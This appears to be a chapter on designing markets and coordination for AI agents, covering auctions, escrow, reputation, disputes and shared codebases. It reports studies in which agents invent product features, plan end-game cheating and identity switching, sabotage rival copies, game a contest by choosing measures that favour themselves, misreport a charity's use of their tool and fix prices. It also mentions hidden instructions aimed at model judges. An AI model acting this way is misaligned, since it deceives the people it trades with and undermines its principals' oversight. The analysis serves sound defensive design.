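The exchange in the barter experiment completed every trade at fixed prices. Agents do worse when they have to choose prices themselves, and the trading rule affects how much worse. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four buyers and four sellers under five trading rules, keeping their values and costs the same under each rule. The best outcome was three trades per period. The table shows averages for four models from 2025.

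| Rule | Share of possible gains | Trades per period | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed bids and asks, matched all at once | 88.6% | 2.55 | 63.8–100% |
| Continuous double auction: agents post or accept offers in turn | 71.5% | 2.42 | 35.2–89.1% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 | 54.8–74.8% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 | 51.1–85.8% |
| Bargaining in random pairs, with one proposal each | 56.4% | 1.91 | 33.2–81.0% |

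A call market is a good default when several buyers and sellers trade interchangeable goods and can wait for a scheduled matching. Each agent only has to choose one price, and the rule determines who trades and at what price. Hiding traders' exact values from one another can also help, as it did for most models in the earlier auction experiments. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous auction than in the call market, so an operator should test the rule with the models that will use it.

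In a continuous double auction, agents can trade without waiting for a set time, but they must decide when to stop holding out for a better price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment in which human traders quickly approached the competitive price. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents achieved only 36 to 67 percent of the possible gains, depending on the round. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini improved from 79 to 91 percent over five rounds, but their prices still varied about three times as much as the human traders' prices.

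Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. Closing a $1 gap this way takes 100 turns, and each round had at most 300. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed, so many rounds ended before good trades could happen. A larger minimum step, such as ten cents, might help, but the study didn't test one. Repetition doesn't always bring prices closer to the competitive level. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) found that sellers in simulated electricity auctions between households pushed prices further above that level over time.

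Posted prices suit standard goods with plenty of stock, because a buyer's agent can accept or move on without bargaining. Chupilkin's version was harsher on buyers than most shops are, because each seller had one unit and buyers chose at the same time, so if several picked the same seller, all but one went without. The side that posted prices also got much less of the gains from trade. Buyers got 83.7 percent when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3 percent when they posted prices themselves. A principal who lets an agent set a posted price should therefore check it against recent sales.

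The low score for bargaining is partly due to random pairing, which would have achieved only 84 percent of the possible gains on average even if every agent had proposed its true value or cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that limit, at 81 percent. Each agent could also make only one proposal, so they couldn't haggle. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI models that could bargain over several rounds achieved about 92 percent of the gains, but only about 67 percent after subtracting the cost of delay. Haggling therefore suits unusual goods or contracts with several terms, provided neither side is in a hurry.

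None of these rules accounts for differences in quality, which matter when agents sell work. One option is to set a minimum quality and choose the cheapest seller that meets it. Another is to score each seller by expected value minus price, as described earlier. Suppose A charges $1 and succeeds 70 percent of the time, B charges $1.50 and succeeds 85 percent, and C charges $2.50 and succeeds 95 percent. With a minimum of 80 percent, B always wins. With a score, B wins a job worth $5, but C wins a job worth $20, because its higher success rate is then worth more than the extra dollar it charges.

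A minimum is easier to use when the buyer can't put a value on each job. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes such a rule for choosing between model providers. The platform gradually identifies which providers meet the minimum, and pays the winner according to the next-best qualifying bid. In the example, B would receive $2.50. As in the MarketBench auctions, B's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. The method suits large numbers of similar tasks with reliable tests, such as routine coding.

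Scoring suits jobs that vary more in value, but it needs a trustworthy quality estimate for each offer, and collecting the offers costs money. *Agora* queries every eligible agent for its confidence on every task, so 1,000 tasks and 20 agents can require 20,000 queries. For jobs worth a few cents, those queries could cost more than choosing a better agent would save.

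## Inspection, escrow and reputation

A matching rule can pick the best offer and still leave the buyer with nothing useful. Suppose a small business's agent hires another agent for $50 to write a program that copies figures from supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and deliver code that doesn't work, but if the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep the code without paying.

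The seller may also wrongly believe that it has finished. Agents can be confident that a job is done without having checked, which Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus* lists among the ways they differ from people. Competition adds a motive to lie. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models some of a product's true features, showed them rival listings and had them write their own listings. Depending on the model, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false, even though they were instructed to be honest.

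### When buyers can't tell good work from bad

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose a working invoice program is worth $60 to a buyer and costs a careful seller $40 to make, while a faulty one is worth $10 and costs $2. If half the sellers are careless and buyers can't tell which, a program is worth $35 to buyers on average. That doesn't cover the careful sellers' costs, so they leave and only faulty programs remain, even though each working program would have created a gain of $20. Working programs stay on sale here only if careful sellers make up at least 60 percent of the market.

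Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found a similar collapse among GPT-5.1 agents. Customers had a big or a small problem, and only the experts knew which. Experts could fix a small problem with a treatment that cost them 2, or either kind with one that cost them 6. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, who could instead stay away and keep 1.6. When they met only once and there were no rules, experts without a stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and the customers stayed away.

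When experts had to solve the problem, every customer took part. Most of the gains still went to the experts, who charged about 8 for either treatment and left the customer with about 2. Letting customers see which treatment they received helped much less, because they looked mainly for low prices and not at which treatment earned the expert more.

The simulation automatically enforced the duty to solve the problem. In a real market, someone has to inspect the work and have the power to withhold payment.

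### A trade with escrow

Escrow provides that power because a third party holds the payment until someone accepts the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The third party is a smart contract, a program that moves money only under fixed rules. For each job, the buyer names an evaluator, who alone can approve the finished work.

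| Step | What happens | What it requires when both sides are software |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The two sides agree on a price and the buyer pays $50 into the contract | A specification, a deadline and a test that the seller can read before starting |
| Delivery | The seller submits a reference to the program, such as its hash | A separate way to send the file, and a check that it matches the hash |
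| Inspection | The evaluator examines the program | Access to the file, and a sealed environment in which to run untrusted code |
| Release or refund | Approval pays the seller; rejection or a missed deadline refunds the buyer | A rule for what happens if nobody responds, and a way to hear disputes |

Under *ERC-8183*, the buyer gets a refund if the evaluator hasn't ruled by the deadline, even if the seller delivered on time. The buyer may also act as evaluator, so a dishonest buyer can take the program and then reject it or let the deadline pass. Crapis and colleagues point out that the buyer can't withdraw the money once work is under way, but this protects the seller only when someone else is the evaluator.

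*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes the opposite default. The seller deposits a bond before starting, and the work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or agents decides. This protects sellers from buyers who never respond, but a buyer whose agent has crashed can't challenge bad work in time and pays for it. Some faults also appear only after the challenge period, for example when a supplier changes its invoice format. The paper would let a fault discovered late lower the seller's reputation even after the seller has been paid.

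### Why testable work is easier to sell

The buyer of the invoice program can prepare 100 invoices with known totals and run the program on them. The test costs almost nothing, and either side can repeat it and get the same result. The buyer should keep some invoices secret until delivery, because otherwise the seller could write a program that only returns the known totals.

Advice and design have no such test. A sensible business plan can fail through bad luck, and the result may take a year to appear. Whether a logo is compelling depends on the client's taste. Tomašev and colleagues expect such work to need either a highly trusted worker or expensive human oversight, and most $15 jobs aren't worth a $20 inspection. They suggest dividing a task until each part can be checked. For a logo, software can check the file format, size and colours, so the buyer could release part of the payment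 once those pass and have a person judge whether to release the rest.

Cryptographic proofs can sometimes replace inspection. A seller can prove that it ran a particular program correctly on particular data without revealing the data. Such a proof suits a buyer who is paying for computation, but it doesn't show that the program was the right one to run.

When inspection is expensive, a buyer can check a sample and require a bond. Suppose a job pays $10, honest work costs the seller $4 and faking it costs nothing. If the buyer inspects one job in ten and withholds payment for fakes, faking earns $9 on average and honest work earns $6. A bond of more than $30, which the seller loses if caught, makes honest work more profitable. But an honest newcomer may not have that much to tie up for a $10 job.

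*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested bonds with GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers had only ratings in one version of the market, while in the other sellers could also back a high-quality claim with $8 in escrow, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. A seller who was caught lost $2 overall, so cheating on a guaranteed product earned less on average than honest selling if buyers challenged more than a quarter of fakes.

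| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gains | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from 13 to 3 percent of sales, and sellers as a group earned more because buyers bought more. An earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues (2025), with human buyers and language-model sellers, found an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect is less certain. In other runs, where sellers could message one another and received news of financial pressure, ratings alone led to only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, fewer than with escrow in the main comparison. Under the threat of a price war, escrow made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 without it. Each condition had only five runs. Buyers also learned the true quality of everything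 they bought, so the experiment supports bonds for testable goods much more than for advice.

### Models as judges

When no test exists for the work, a language model can review it for a few cents. But Strange Loop Canon reports that agents readily adopt the other side's view when challenged, which makes them poor judges and auditors. A seller might argue with the judge until it approves, or hide instructions to the judge in the delivered file, an attack Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

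Yang and colleagues showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Gemma 3 chose the false listing 80 percent of the time when that listing had one invented feature, and Llama 3.3 chose it almost every time. The models had no way to know which features were false, which is why a judge shouldn't rely on the seller's description. The judge should see the original request, the work itself and any test results, and the seller should have no chance to lobby it.

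When several judges vote, the majority can overrule one that makes a mistake. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and one hidden instruction could fool all of them. Tomašev and colleagues describe schemes that pay judges who agree with the majority, but these schemes also pay judges who make the same mistake as the majority.

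An evaluator also needs the option to abstain. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers examined a case in which an evaluator approved a job even though its own confidence rating was "insufficient". It could only approve, reject, or let the deadline pass and face a penalty. Payment can bias the verdict too. In Crapis and colleagues' sample code, the evaluator can collect a fee for approving work but gets nothing for rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove that incentive.

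### Building a reputation score

Escrow limits the damage from a bad seller, but a buyer would rather avoid one. Fradkin and Krishnan propose a quality score that could combine how well an agent's stated chances of success have matched its benchmark results, its record on similar tasks, and how often an outside checker has accepted its work. They don't give a formula, but a simple one shows how the parts could fit together.

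Suppose a seller claims a 90 percent chance of success, but its past claims have been 15 points too high, so the corrected figure is 75 percent. Buyers accepted 16 of its last 20 similar jobs, and an outside checker accepted 6 of another 10. A marketplace might count the corrected claim as 10 past jobs and give half weight to the jobs that only the buyer rated, since buyers miss some faults. The score is then (7.5 + 8 + 6) / 30, or about 72 percent. A rival that claims only 80 percent but has a record to match would rank higher. These weights are guesses, and a real marketplace would have to adjust them until the scores predicted later results.

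It matters whether an agent's past tasks resemble the new one because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy jobs. A seller's success with invoices in one tidy format is weak evidence that it can process a thousand scanned receipts.

Records also go out of date. Since the same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another, a seller could earn a good reputation with an expensive setup and then switch to a cheap one. It makes more sense for a marketplace to keep a permanent record for the operator alongside a separate one for each version, because if it kept only version records, a seller could escape a bad one by announcing an update. It also makes sense to retest the agent after a major change. A 50-task test has a margin of error of about 12 points at a 75 percent success rate, so it can detect a fall to 50 percent but not one to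 70.

### Cheap names and false ratings

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyses markets where sellers can change names. Buyers have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, since it might be a returning cheat. Suppose new sellers earn $4 less per job than established ones for their first 20 jobs. Abandoning a name then costs $80, which deters any fraud worth less than that. But every honest newcomer also pays the $80, which is the social cost in the title. An entry fee has a similar effect. A credential that each person or company can obtain only once avoids much of the cost, provided someone can verify it.

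Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers about their plans in the ratings-only market. The answers showed that all of them intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and that about 63 percent intended to return under a new identity.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated 12 sellers of used cars, some of them run by a single fraudster. When one of the fraudster's identities fell below a rating of 0.3, a new one with a starting rating of 0.8 replaced it. Friedman and Resnick's argument suggests that newcomers should start much lower. The fraudster took less than 5 percent of revenue with three false identities and 10 to 17 percent with nine, depending on the model used for the buyers. With nine, buyers also became wary and bids fell from about ten to six per round, so honest sellers lost business too.

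Honest sellers in that market had nearly perfect ratings and the false identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Telling buyers to compare price, rating and description cut the fraudster's share by about 30 percent when the fraudster ran half the sellers. Erlei and Meub found a related problem when their agents interacted over 16 rounds. Letting customers recognise individual experts raised total income from $234 to $322 when experts had no stated goal. When experts were told to maximise their own earnings, it lowered total income from about $244 to $155, because customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them as long as prices were low. A marketplace can avoid relying on buyers' attention by building reputation into the rule that ranks offers.

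Ratings may be false. A seller can hire itself under a second identity, approve the work and give itself top marks. With a 2 percent platform fee, 100 fake jobs at $10 each cost the seller $20, because it gets the rest of the money back. Competitors can also report failures that never happened. Ratings should therefore count for more when an outside checker has seen the work.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for marketplaces that must rely on complaints they can't verify. In their simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, so the penalty started only when a seller's complaint rate passed 7.5 percent. The penalty was up to 4.6 times as heavy for a top-rated seller, because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty.

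The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but by itself it barely changed what those sellers wrote. They became more honest only when their scaffold responded to a falling rating with a note telling them to reconsider what they had changed. The note, combined with a memory of past rating drops, cut false claims by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Sellers normally control their own scaffolds, so a marketplace can't count on them to add such a note.

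### How agent-hiring markets settle disputes

Virtuals Protocol runs a market in which agents hire one another. Its *ACP CLI* instructions tell agents to treat the market as their "first instinct" for work that a specialist agent could do. The client's agent creates a job, and the provider proposes a price. The client then pays into escrow in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The escrow contract holds the money until the provider submits the work and the client approves or rejects it.

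Forkast's *The machine as buyer* identifies the market's protocol as *ERC-8183* and considers the built-in evaluator its main distinction. Under that standard, the evaluator's verdict is final and can't be taken to arbitration, so the outcome of any dispute depends on whom the two sides chose to judge the work. If the client is the judge, a provider whose good work is rejected has no appeal. Suppose a job costs $9 to do and 5 percent of clients reject good work to avoid paying. The provider has to charge about $9.47 to break even, so honest clients pay more to cover the losses from dishonest ones. Crapis and colleagues recommend requiring evaluators to stake money on valuable jobs and recording outcomes in a public reputation system, which would let providers avoid clients with suspicious records.

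Abba Baba, a smaller market, does hear disputes. Its *Dispute Resolution* lists three grounds: the result never arrived, it contained harmful code or data, or it had nothing to do with the request. Mediocre work isn't a ground for dispute, so reviewers avoid the hardest judgements, but buyers of advice have little protection. Company staff review every dispute during the market's test phase. In a blog post, Abba Baba (2026) argued that human review taking 48 to 72 hours is too slow for agents that make decisions in seconds, and that the queue would grow with the market.

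Some purchases are too small to justify these protections. If a seller returns rubbish for a one-cent data lookup, the buyer can stop using that seller. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a market for agents in June 2026 with escrow for complex work and instant payment for standard services, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). However, OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* lists escrow as "coming soon", so announcements are weak evidence that such protection is already in use.

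*ADRP* (2026), a September IETF draft, would add a dispute process to payment systems such as AP2. An agent could flag a problem, but the flag would expire unless the agent's principal confirmed it. Only the principal could file a binding dispute, and filing would require a fee. An arbitrator could then release the money, refund it or split it. The fee would discourage frivolous claims and stop a faulty agent from filing thousands of them. But disputing a $3 job would be pointless if filing cost $5, so buyers of small jobs would still depend on automatic tests and the seller's reputation.

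## Coordinating shared work without a manager

Escrow suits work that one agent finishes and hands to another, but it doesn't help when several agents change the same thing at once. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price, and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever the price changes. A second agent, unaware of this, adds a function that updates many prices at once. Each change works by itself, but together they can leave the service showing a price of 100 after it has fallen to 80, because the new function doesn't delete the old copies.

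Work that splits into independent parts avoids this problem. If ten agents each proofread a different chapter, one agent's mistake affects only its own chapter. When the parts depend on one another, agents need shared state, a current record of what the others have changed and decided. With that record, the second agent could have learned about the copies. Agents also need ownership, so that one of them is responsible for the price code and the rest ask before changing it. They also need a way to settle conflicts, such as a test of the combined program or a person who can decide. A manager can provide all this, but agents working for different principals often have no manager in common.

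### A search that splits easily

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents got identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

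With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the agents with the forum used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the 266 flaws were also outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Dividing all 27 million tokens by the roughly 133 flaws in the core code gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. Anthropic considers these rates comparable, which is reasonable because the second is based on only 21 flaws.

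The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible should use both. The agents with the forum could choose where to look, and they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They didn't have to rely on one another's work, so poor coordination would have done little damage.

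### Building one program together

Anthropic next gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and each change took effect only when someone merged it into the main version. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents made 980, but merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned those that did.

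Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but largely by working separately. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Strange Loop Canon likewise observed that agents tend to finish things alone rather than ask, negotiate or wait. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Merge rate alone is therefore a poor measure of teamwork, since 80 agents could reach 100 percent by writing 80 unrelated programs. Every model built bad games, so better coordination did not produce a better one.

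*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent added a feature to the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together, because they never discussed what the code should do.

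*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests from different people. In a simplified example, one person wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option to sort it in descending order. One program can do both, but if two agents rewrite the same line separately, their versions will conflict. In other tasks, the agents write separate code that has to exchange data in the same format. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

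| Arrangement | Requests that change the same code | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, told to agree on each change by message | 22% | 71% |
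| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

With 50 tasks in the first column and 35 in the second, small differences could be due to chance. The drop from 62 to 16 percent is much too large to be chance, and six combinations of other models and scaffolds showed the same pattern. Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as having them work at the same time. But it would be far too slow for 100 agents, because the last would have to wait for the other 99.

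The agents that could message each other usually discussed the right part of the code, but they left about a third of the messages unread. They read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Delivering messages automatically may not be enough, because the scaffold in *CooperBench* did this and its pairs of agents still failed.

Giving one agent ownership of disputed code looks more promising. When agents knew each other's requests, they assigned the code to one of them in 85 percent of their conversations about clashing changes. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for runs without one. Some of this gap may exist because easier tasks are also easier to divide.

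Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often such conflicts arise. Xia and colleagues looked for them in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. In 834 runs, agents' changes passed separately and failed together only once. When the researchers deliberately changed functions that an agent relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed. The rate for unreviewed work could be anywhere between these extremes, because the real changes had already been through a review that may have removed conflicts. A short message describing the change rescued 82 percent of the runs with deliberately changed functions. The researchers generated that message from the finished change, but agents at work would have to describe plans that they might still revise.

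### Shared records, claims and roles

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the manager with a task list and a shared log. An agent claims a task before starting it, and the first claim wins. Agents post useful findings and failed approaches as they work. In one run, an agent adjusting the design of an optical device saw that another agent had claimed the same settings, so it stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

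Two Claude Opus 5.5 agents that shared a list and log averaged 93 percent accuracy on ten long command-line tasks, compared with 82 percent for one agent. The pair took 65 minutes on average, while the single agent took 131, and cost slightly less. A pair of GPT-6 Astra agents was also faster and more accurate than one, but cost about 50 percent more. Ten tasks are too few to measure the accuracy gain well.

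The effect on speed is clearer, because Mao and colleagues also removed one feature at a time. When agents couldn't see what their partner was doing, pairs of either model were slower than a single agent. When direct messages replaced the log, the pairs were only 3 to 9 percent faster than one agent. Messages don't build up into a record that agents can search or correct, so agents are more likely to miss earlier findings.

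Much larger groups can use the same method. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked together to rebuild the document converter pandoc without seeing its code. After six hours, one agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and only 55 percent for 1,024. The groups had equal time but not equal computing power, so this is evidence for using a large group when a deadline matters more than cost.

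No one gave these agents roles, but some in the largest group came to specialise in merging other agents' work. Assigned roles have had mixed results. In the fantasy game experiment, telling agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. But when Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a team of equals, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the company separated planners from workers. Cursor was describing its own engineering work, so other changes may have contributed to any improvement.

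There is better evidence for having agents claim tasks than for giving them roles, but claims need careful rules. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler without a manager. According to InfoQ (2026), an agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the second had to choose another. Cursor tried locks that let only one agent at a time update a shared file, but 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents also failed while holding a lock. A claim should therefore cover a small piece of work and expire if the agent holding it stops. Claims also have to come early, because *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that assigning files in advance worked better than warning agents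 about conflicts afterward. It also found that vague warnings hardly helped.

The largest group so far had more human direction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down, settling a famous open problem. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and moved in agents from other problems. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. The agents had one goal, and software could check the finished proof, so they had less to settle among themselves than agents with different principals would.

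### Why copies of one model act alike

Copies of one model have the same training, so if they also have the same instructions and see the same situation, they have little reason to choose differently. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

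Choosing the same task wastes work, so it does more harm than choosing the same name. Suppose 30 agents face 30 equally useful tasks. If 18 choose the same task and the other 12 each choose a different one, the group covers 13 tasks. If they chose at random, they would cover about 19 on average, and if each claimed an unclaimed task on a shared list, they would cover all 30. Communication doesn't always prevent duplication. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to create something impressive, over half built one of the same two kinds of program.

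Designers can give the copies different starting points. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, all 16 agents in the compiler project at first hit the same bug when they tried to compile Linux. They made progress once each agent compiled different files and an existing compiler handled the rest. Zhan and colleagues staggered the starts by adding one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour, so later agents could see what earlier ones had claimed.

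Similar agents can also overwhelm a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They began sending requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Free messages caused the same kind of congestion in the contractor simulation. In the job system, giving agents numbered places in a queue would remove their reason to keep sending requests.

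Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but whether this works depends on how willing the agents are to cooperate. A private channel can also help agents collude against outsiders, as sellers did when they fixed prices in another Anthropic test.

Anthropic expects agents with different developers and histories to behave less uniformly than its test groups did. Variety is especially useful when one agent checks the others. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they check, preferably one from another model family.

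### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. They all know that flat A is cheaper and closer to work, but only one knows that its roof leaks badly. In this situation, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option, and facts held by single members reveal the right one. According to *Consilience* (2026), research on people since 1985 has found that groups mostly discuss what several members already know.

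Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents and 400 discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 percent of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the problem was in the discussion. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used the same comparison to separate communication failures from reasoning failures.

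In another Anthropic test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent wasn't warned that any of them might lie. It could detect the lies because the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict the others. Mythos 5 stayed about 85 percent accurate as that rate increased, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to as low as 62 percent.

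Making agents more trusting would help the one that knows about the roof, but it would also help the liar. Making them more sceptical would hinder both. Suppose the shared facts suggest a 25 percent chance that flat A has a serious leak, and one agent then reports a leak. If that agent always reports real leaks and invents one 5 percent of the time when there is none, the chance of a leak rises to 87 percent, and the report should decide the matter. If it invents one 60 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 36 percent, so the report should not decide the matter.

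Agents therefore need information about each source, such as its past accuracy, or evidence they can check. In the test with the liar, other sources could contradict a false report. When only one agent has seen the roof, no other source can do that, so the group should ask for a photo or an inspection. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that agents can become better at judging whom to believe without simply becoming more or less trusting.

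### When the group's record is wrong

The AI Village, a long-running project by the research initiative AI Digest, shows how a group of agents can mislead itself even when none of its members lies. Its 27 agents run on various models and pursue goals together for eight hours a day, using chat, email and shared documents. The project has no control group, so it can reveal kinds of failure but not how common they are. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer and wrote about it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

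When an agent's memory file gets too long, the agent summarises it, and may keep a conclusion but leave out the doubts about it. During a project on poverty, the agents built a tool that checks which benefits people can claim, and offered it to charities. One charity politely declined. The agents recorded this as a sign that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity was using it to screen over 100 million people. In another case, agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When humans told them so, the agents trusted their own records of the search instead.

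A shared record should therefore link each claim to the original evidence, such as the charity's email. A correction from a person with authority should override what the agents agreed among themselves. The agents also have to use the record. Kozobarich reports that the agents wrote guides without directing newcomers to them, and wrote down lessons they later had to relearn.

An agent also has to be responsible for deciding when to stop. In five minutes of discussion, agents expanded a plan for a scavenger hunt to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a data dashboard. Each addition made sense given the previous ones, but no agent was responsible for checking whether the whole plan was still feasible.

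### When agents have incompatible goals

In most of these examples, good coordination would have let every agent succeed. Anthropic also tested goals that can't all be met. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, and the conflict escalated.

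Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, though in some of them one agent first shut the others out and only later reversed this. More capable models could also take forceful action sooner.

Truces often began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Some agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assigned task. If the three had worked for different principals, two would have lost a contest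 they didn't know about.

Training agents to give way more readily would not solve this. Anderson points out that agents also need to resist a group that draws them away from their assigned task, without pursuing that task so hard that they start a fight. A claims list would have shown, before any work began, that three agents planned to rewrite the same program in three different languages. The scaffold could then have paused all three and asked the people who gave the instructions which language to use.

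## Preventing price-fixing and manipulation

Agents that cooperate can harm the people they trade with. Sellers' agents may avoid conflict by keeping prices high. A buyer's agent that believes whatever it reads may pay those prices or choose a dishonest seller.

### Why repetition can keep prices high

Suppose four sellers offer the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and 100 buyers want one each. If all four charge $20, each sells to 25 buyers and makes a profit of $250 a round. A seller that charges $19.99 gets all 100 buyers and makes almost $1,000. Every seller has this incentive, so if they compete only once, they should undercut one another until the price is close to $10. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

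When the same sellers meet repeatedly, rivals can respond to a price cut. Suppose that after anyone undercuts, all four sellers charge $10 from then on and earn nothing. The undercutter gets almost $1,000 once, while a seller that keeps sharing the market gets $250 every round. If each round's profit counts for 75 percent as much as the previous round's, sharing is worth 250 / (1 − 0.75) = $1,000, so it is more profitable than undercutting at 75 percent or above.

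To keep prices high, two sellers must each value the next period's profit at least 50 percent as much as this period's. With eight sellers the threshold is 87.5 percent, so high prices should be harder to sustain. But an agent that resets its price every hour has little reason to value the next hour's profit much less than this hour's, so even eight such agents could keep the price at $20 without exchanging a message.

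The same reasoning works for any price between $10 and $20, so we can't use it to predict where prices will settle. A high price costs buyers money and, as in bargaining, prevents some worthwhile sales.

### GPT-4 and the fear of a price war

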